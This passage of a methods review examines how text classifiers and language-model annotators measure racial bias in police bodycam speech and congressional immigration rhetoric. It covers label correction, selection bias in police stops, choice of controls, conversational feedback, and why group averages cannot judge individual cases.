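The correction makes the estimate less precise. The uncorrected gap is 4.5 points, plus or minus 1, while the corrected gap is zero, plus or minus about 2.1, provided that g is a well-calibrated probability rather than a yes or no. The 2,000 human labels alone would give a gap of zero, plus or minus 2.6. In this example, adding the classifier's 20,000 labels therefore improves precision about as much as adding 1,000 human labels would, and a more accurate classifier would improve it more.

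The method lets researchers sample some kinds of text more heavily than others, but they must know every text's probability of being sampled, and none can be zero. All the texts must be available from the start, so a sample of this year's footage can't correct scores for next year's. The method corrects averages but leaves individual labels as unreliable as before, so it is useful for comparing groups but not for deciding which recording an auditor should watch.

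Human labels can be wrong too. Chew and Williams address the common case in which ordinary annotators label the sample and an expert settles only some of the labels. They apply the correction twice, first using the expert's decisions to correct the annotators' labels and then using those corrected labels to correct the program's. The expert can review a larger share of the texts on which annotators disagreed, but must also review some on which they agreed, because they may have made the same mistake. In simulations, this method reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone.

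For a subjective quality like respect, this method treats the label that the expert procedure would produce as the truth. The Los Angeles ratings suggest that the label "respectful" will be more common if the expert is a former officer, and whose judgment should count can't be decided statistically.

A simpler precaution is to report agreement separately for each group, both among annotators and between annotators and the classifier, because a single figure can hide poor agreement on one group. Card and colleagues compared agreement on old and recent speeches, but comparing agreement on speeches about different nationalities would test their comparisons more directly. A study would need about 480 labelled utterances per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false alarm rates of 5% and 10%, and the Oakland students rated only 102 utterances to white drivers. Reporting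 agreement by group also can't reveal a prejudice that the annotators share.

### Language models as annotators

Researchers increasingly ask a large language model to label texts, which removes the need for training examples. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how often this changes a study's conclusion. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science and had 18 models label the texts, using several wordings of the instructions. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression on the human labels and on the model's labels, and counted an error if the two conclusions differed.

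GPT-4o, the best model in the test, produced a significant difference in 26.3% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, it missed 31.7% and reversed 4.3%. Giving the two kinds of case equal weight, the overall error rate is

(26.3% + 31.7% + 4.3%) / 2 = 31%

The smallest models were wrong half the time, compared with 53% for labels assigned at random. Accuracy did not reliably predict whether a model would lead to correct conclusions. On one task, some models with F1 scores of 93% still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

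A dishonest researcher could also exploit these errors. By choosing among the models and instructions, they could get a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, and reverse 68.3% of the real differences. Baumann and colleagues call this "LLM hacking", by analogy with p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one is significant.

The 31% figure overstates how bad the labels are in one way, because it counts a conclusion as changed even if a p-value only moves from 0.04 to 0.06. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold. A second panel of careful human annotators would also change some conclusions, so comparing the models with such a panel would be a fairer test. However, the researchers made the test easier by removing texts on which the human annotators disagreed, and such texts are common in ratings of respect and tone.

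GPT-4o and the other models tested are now well behind the best ones. Larger models did better in the test, so current models probably make fewer of these errors, but newer work suggests the problem remains. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) finds that models with similar headline scores can disagree in ways that change scientific conclusions. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that models also err in different directions. A lenient model can make an online community look safer than it is, and one that favors neutral labels can make public opinion look less polarized. A researcher who switches models halfway through a project could reverse a conclusion without changing the analysis.

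Human labels are the best protection against false positives. With only 100 human labels and no model, Baumann and colleagues got a false positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. Design-based supervised learning and a similar method also reduced false positives, but they increased the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall error rate was about 20%.

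*Artificial intelligence in police research* tested commercial software on footage from a randomized trial of de-escalation training in Virginia Beach. Human coders had found that trained officers were more likely to start a personal conversation, repeated commands less often and showed somewhat more empathy. The software, TrustStat, reproduced none of these effects, but it gave trained officers higher scores for respect, calm and tone, which the human coders had not measured. The researchers conclude that both methods show the training worked, but the results only weakly support the software, because its scores correlated with the human codes at 0.38 at most. Polis Solutions, which makes TrustStat, also designed the training and declined to explain how the software computes its scores.

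Models that take video as input instead of a transcript make errors on much simpler questions. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* reports that the best of 12 general-purpose models correctly identified events such as handcuffing in about 77% of one-minute clips. The 12 included GPT-4.1, which is now dated.

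## When a difference in language shows bias

Even if a program measured respect perfectly, officers' average scores with Black and white drivers could differ for reasons other than bias, or be equal despite bias. The comparison depends on which encounters are in the data, what the researchers control for, and how much of the officer's speech is a reply to the driver's.

### Who enters the data

Police footage covers only the people officers chose to stop. Suppose officers see 200 white and 200 Black drivers, and in each group 100 have committed a serious offence and 100 a trivial one. Officers stop every driver who committed a serious offence, but they stop drivers for trivial offences only if they are Black.

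| Drivers | Seen | Stopped | Treated disrespectfully | Rate among those stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, serious offence | 100 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| White, trivial offence | 100 | 0 | 0 | none stopped |
| Black, serious offence | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Black, trivial offence | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| All white drivers | 200 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| All Black drivers | 200 | 200 | 50 | 25% |

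Officers were ruder to Black drivers than to white drivers in comparable stops, and they stopped 100 Black drivers for things they ignored in white drivers. But someone who has only the footage, with no record of how serious each offence was, will find disrespect in 25% of stops of Black drivers and 30% of stops of white drivers, and may conclude that officers are kinder to Black drivers.

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, show how to correct such a comparison. Let ρ be the share of stopped Black drivers whom officers would have let pass if they had been white. Then

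effect of race on stopped Black drivers = observed gap + ρ × rate among stopped white drivers

In the table, this is −5 + 0.5 × 30 = +10 percentage points, or 20 of the 200 stops. Ten of those 20 come from the extra disrespect in serious stops, and the other ten from disrespect in stops that should not have happened. The formula assumes that officers meet Black and white drivers in otherwise similar circumstances, and that they never stop anyone only for being white.

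Police records don't contain ρ, so Knox and colleagues estimated it from earlier studies of New York, which put it at roughly a third. They reanalyzed about 5 million street stops from 2003 to 2013, in which officers used force against Black and Hispanic people 779,894 times. The usual comparison implies that about 10% of these uses of force would not have happened to a white person. Accounting for ρ raises the figure to 39%. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026) later reported in *Corrigendum* that some of the other estimates for Black civilians used a ρ of 0.35 instead of the stated 0.32, which changed those estimates slightly.

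Counting the people whom officers saw but did not stop would be better. Knox and colleagues suggest using highway cameras, which photograph every passing car, and matching the license plates to police records. In the example, this count would show that officers treated 15% of all white drivers and 25% of all Black drivers disrespectfully.

### Whether controls can repair the comparison

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, are more optimistic about data that start from a biased decision. They consider a prosecutor who reads an arrest file and decides whether to press charges. The police may have arrested Black people on weaker grounds, but the prosecutor knows only what is in the file. Researchers who have the whole file can therefore compare cases that are alike except for race and attribute any difference in charging to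 the prosecutor, even if the arrests were biased. This requires "subset ignorability", which means that among cases in the data with the same recorded features, race does not help predict how the prosecutor would have treated the case if the file had listed a given race.

Gaebler and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which the police discriminated. When the analysis included everything the prosecutor had seen, about 95% of the confidence intervals contained the true effect, as they should. When it left out the officer's report, at most 30% did. In real records of 25,918 felony arrests, prosecutors charged Black people 0.8 percentage points less often than similar white people (confidence interval −1.8 to 0.2). But the researchers calculate that, in an extreme case, a missing factor as influential as all the recorded factors combined, excluding the alleged offences, could hide an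 effect of more than 13 points.

In their reply, *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) argue that in police stops the condition holds only if different errors happen to cancel exactly. In the table above, Black drivers are stopped for both serious and trivial offences and white drivers only for serious ones, so the groups are comparable only if officers are equally disrespectful in both kinds of stop. Recording the seriousness of each offence would solve the problem in this example, but not if officers also act on a suspicion or a bad mood that they never write down, because that can affect both whether they stop someone and how they speak.

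For studies of officers' language, Knox and colleagues have the stronger argument. Gaebler and colleagues themselves say that discrimination is hard to measure when the same person makes both decisions, as when an officer stops someone and then uses force. In a traffic stop, the officer who chooses the car usually also speaks to the driver. Stops made after dark might avoid this problem. If officers can't see the driver's race before they reach the window, race can't have influenced the stop, and a gap in respect would be easier to interpret.

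The direction of the error is also harder to predict for language than for force. Knox and colleagues assume that officers are no more likely to use force in optional stops than in stops they would make regardless of the person's race. For speech, the opposite is plausible, because an officer who stops a car on a hunch may be curt from the start. If officers were disrespectful in 60% of the trivial stops in the table instead of 10%, the footage would show a gap of 20 points (50% against 30%), twice the gap in comparable serious stops. In Oakland, the seriousness of the offence did not predict respect, so selection by seriousness probably changed the gap very little, but nobody recorded how suspicious the officers were.

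Officers may also differ in whom they meet. In *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*, Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026) reanalyzed the New York data, allowing for both this and biased stops. With plausible levels of bias in stops, they too found a large racial disparity in force. But if officers who use force more readily were slightly more likely than others on the same patrol to meet Black and Hispanic people, that alone could account for the disparity. Census data suggest that most patrol areas are mixed enough for this to happen, though the analysis doesn't show that it does.

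Officers may speak more curtly to Black drivers on average because officers who are curt with everyone patrol the streets where more Black people drive. Comparing how each officer speaks to Black and white drivers rules out this explanation, so the comparison of 90 Oakland officers who stopped both is more valuable than its size suggests.

### Searches, citations and other controls

Adjusting for a search can hide bias, and not adjusting for it can exaggerate bias. Suppose officers are disrespectful in 40% of stops with a search and 10% of stops without one, whatever the driver's race. They search 50% of Black drivers and 10% of white drivers. Then

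disrespect towards Black drivers = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%

disrespect towards white drivers = 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10% = 13%

The gap in disrespect is 12 points, but it disappears when researchers compare searched drivers with searched drivers and unsearched with unsearched. If officers had good grounds for every extra search, such as a warrant or drugs in plain view, then zero is the right estimate of the bias. If they searched Black drivers on weaker grounds, this comparison leaves out the disrespect that biased searches caused. Officers may have had good grounds for only some of the extra searches. If good grounds explain 15 of the 40 points by which the search rates differ, they account for 4.5 points of the gap, and bias accounts for the other 7.5.

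Biased citations, which Zhang raised as a problem for the Oakland controls, could instead make the raw gap in respect too small. Officers there spoke slightly more respectfully in stops that ended in a citation, so citing too readily would raise the average respect shown to Black drivers.

A reasonable rule is to control for factors settled before the officer could react to the driver's race, such as the time of day, and to report results with and without controls for anything the officer decided later. Some factors, such as the recorded offence, are hard to classify. The offence may have prompted the stop, but an officer who has already decided to stop someone can usually find a violation to write down.

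Researchers must also decide what they mean by an effect of race. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, gives the example of a prosecutor comparing a Black and a white arrestee. If the researcher holds the place of arrest equal, both may come from Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn where a white arrestee is unusual. Or each could come from a neighborhood typical of their group. Leavitt shows that both comparisons are proper causal effects, although many researchers accept only the first, and that one randomized experiment can estimate either.

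The choice of what to hold constant can change the conclusion. Leavitt reanalyzed an experiment in which Hispanic voters judged political candidates. The voters preferred Hispanic candidates when the candidates' other traits varied with ethnicity, as they do in society, but showed no preference when those traits were equal. Similarly, a police study that controls for neighborhood, car and dialect tests whether officers respond to race apart from those things. Without these controls, it tests whether Black drivers hear different language in the circumstances in which officers usually meet them. A gap found without the controls could include officers' reactions to dialect, which many people would also consider racial bias.

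Equal treatment of similar cases can still burden one group more. Among 1,637 drug possession cases, Gaebler and colleagues found nearly identical charging rates by race, yet 62% of the people charged were Black, far more than the Black share of the county's population. Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of race, from disparate impact, which means that a policy harms one group more without good reason, even if nobody intended it. Suppose a department has officers begin every stop in certain districts by ordering the driver to keep both hands on the wheel, and Black drivers are stopped disproportionately in those districts. Black drivers would hear the order more often even if every officer applied the rule identically to everyone. Whether that gap is bias depends on whether the department had a good reason for choosing those districts.

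### When the driver's words shape the officer's

Conversation creates a similar problem, because people tend to match each other's manner. Suppose an officer and a driver each pick up half of the other's departure from ordinary politeness. In one case, officers are 0.05 points less respectful to Black drivers from the outset, and the drivers only react. In another, officers only react, but Black drivers expect trouble and are 0.10 points curter from the outset. After a few exchanges, the gap in the officers' speech is the same:

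officers start it: 0.05 / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.067

drivers start it: 0.5 × 0.10 / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.067

A study that averages over whole stops can't distinguish these cases. Controlling for what drivers say doesn't help either, because in the first case the officers' behavior causes the drivers' curtness, so the control would remove part of the effect.

The opening of a stop does distinguish the two cases, because the gap there is 0.05 if officers start it and zero if drivers do. Voigt and colleagues found a gap in the first 5% of each stop, which counts against drivers starting it. This doesn't explain why the gap grew afterwards, since either side could have caused the increase. It also doesn't rule out a selection effect, because the officer may arrive with the suspicion that led to the stop.

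Measuring the opening as a percentage also makes its length depend on how the stop turned out. Five percent of an 11-minute stop is about half a minute, but five percent of a 40-minute stop is two minutes, enough for several replies. If stops of Black drivers are longer on average, the "opening" will include more of what those drivers say. A fixed number of words, such as the 45 that Rho and colleagues used in their study of escalated stops, avoids this problem.

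### Changes in speeches and changes in speakers

In Congress, the equivalent of selection is who holds office and who chooses to speak. Suppose the average tone of a 100-member party's speeches on immigration falls from +10 to −10. Every member might have become 20 points more negative. Or no member's tone might have changed, if 50 members at +20 retired and were replaced by 50 at −20 while the other 50 stayed at 0. The average could also fall this much with the same members and no change in anyone's tone. If half the members are always at +20 and half always at −20, this happens when the first half goes from giving three-quarters of the speeches to one-quarter.

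Card and colleagues' main results average over each party's speeches, so any of these explanations could have contributed to the trends. The difference matters because the first explanation is about what changed members' minds, or at least their language, and the second is about whom voters elected. Card and colleagues report that members' tone is weakly correlated with public opinion in their states, and that the tone of House members does not differ systematically between election years and other years. Neither result shows how much each explanation contributed. The usual way to find out is to track the same members across several Congresses, giving each a separate baseline. That would leave out about 15% of the speeches, which lack a named speaker or party.

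### Whether stressing crime is bias

When discussing immigration, Republicans now use words about crime and legality more than Democrats do, and members of Congress use them more in speeches about Mexican immigrants than about European ones. Whether this is bias or a policy position depends partly on what counts as a legitimate reason for the difference, which is disputed.

The best case for calling an emphasis on crime in immigration debates a policy position is that members of Congress make laws, and a member who wants to enforce the law against unauthorized entry has to talk about people who break it. Debating immigration bills also involves words about legality, whatever the speaker's attitude. Democrats are selective too, since they stress families and contributions. If stressing crime is bias, then so is leaving it out, and a measure that counts only one of these as bias favors one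 side of a political disagreement. A member can also sincerely believe that smuggling harms migrants.

The best case for calling the difference bias is that the law is not a neutral explanation for it. Congress excluded Chinese laborers while describing Chinese immigrants as criminal and threatening, and the exclusion then made Chinese immigration a question of legality. Card and colleagues cite scholars who argue that many modern immigration laws were written with Mexican immigrants in mind. Explaining the language by the law would then be like controlling for whether police searched a driver when the decision to search was itself biased. The law also doesn't explain why speakers describe people as if they were animals or cargo, since no policy requires that. And it is hard to explain why the same themes of crime, labor and legality were attached to two such different groups a century apart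 unless they partly reflect a habit of talking about unwelcome foreigners.

A difference between the parties in how often they mention crime is weak evidence of bias, because the parties want different laws. A difference in how nationalities are described is stronger evidence if it appears in the same member's speeches on the same kind of question, for example if a senator calls Mexicans who overstay a visa "criminals" and Irish people who do so "hard-working families". Comparing members who voted the same way on a bill would also help show which differences in language their position doesn't explain. Card and colleagues' published comparisons average over many bills and speakers, so the differences they report could reflect either bias or policy positions.

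### Whose bias a collection of text contains

Unlike a speech, a word embedding has no speaker to question, and it may not show whether many writers share a mild association or a few have a strong one. Suppose 100 writers each mention a group ten times. In one collection, every writer uses the word "crime" in one of the ten mentions. In another, ten writers use it every time and the other 90 never do. In both collections, the word appears in 100 of the 1,000 mentions, so if the surrounding words are otherwise alike, the vectors will be about the same.

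An association in a text may not reflect the writer's own views. A newspaper that quotes hostile politicians includes their words in its text. Publishers decide which books to print, and libraries decide which to keep. A collection with one copy of each book gives a bestseller no more weight than a book of the same length that hardly anyone read. An embedding trained on the books of the 1950s is therefore reasonable evidence of how published books of that decade described women, but much weaker evidence of what most people believed, since most people wrote no books.

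Researchers can recover some of this information by training vectors on each writer separately, as Ash and colleagues did with judges, but this method needs over a million words per person. For a newspaper or a library, resampling whole documents can at least show whether the result depends on a few writers.

### One officer, one speech, one text

A gap between averages doesn't show which cases produced it. In Oakland, roughly 11.3% of utterances to Black drivers and 7.0% of utterances to white drivers were in the least respectful tenth. Even if bias caused the entire gap, it would account for about 38% of those utterances to Black drivers (4.3 of every 11.3). The other 62% would have been just as disrespectful to a white driver, and the scores can't be used to tell the two groups apart. Similarly, Knox and colleagues write that even with complete counts of everyone whom officers saw, it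 is "impossible to determine whether any individual stop was racially discriminatory."

One officer's stops rarely provide enough data to show whether the officer treats Black and white drivers differently. Suppose an officer is disrespectful in 40% of stops of Black drivers and 30% of stops of white drivers. An analyst would need about 350 stops of each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At four stops a month, the average in the Oakland data, that would take about 15 years. Testing many officers produces false alarms, because at the usual 5% threshold about 5 in every 100 officers who treat everyone alike would appear to favor one group.

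A department with no average racial gap in how politely its officers speak to drivers can still have officers who treat Black and white drivers differently. If one officer is ruder to Black drivers and another is ruder to white drivers by the same amount, the two differences can cancel out. A department can reasonably use a gap to decide what to teach all its officers or which recordings to review, since neither step accuses anyone. Disciplining an officer requires someone to watch the stop, find out what the officer knew at the time, and compare the stop with similar ones the officer handled.

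The same applies to a speech or a book. A speaker who mentions crime may be quoting an opponent or discussing a bill about smuggling, and a reader can usually find out which. In the second collection above, 90 of the 100 writers never linked the group to crime, so a reader who judged any one of them by the average would probably be wrong.
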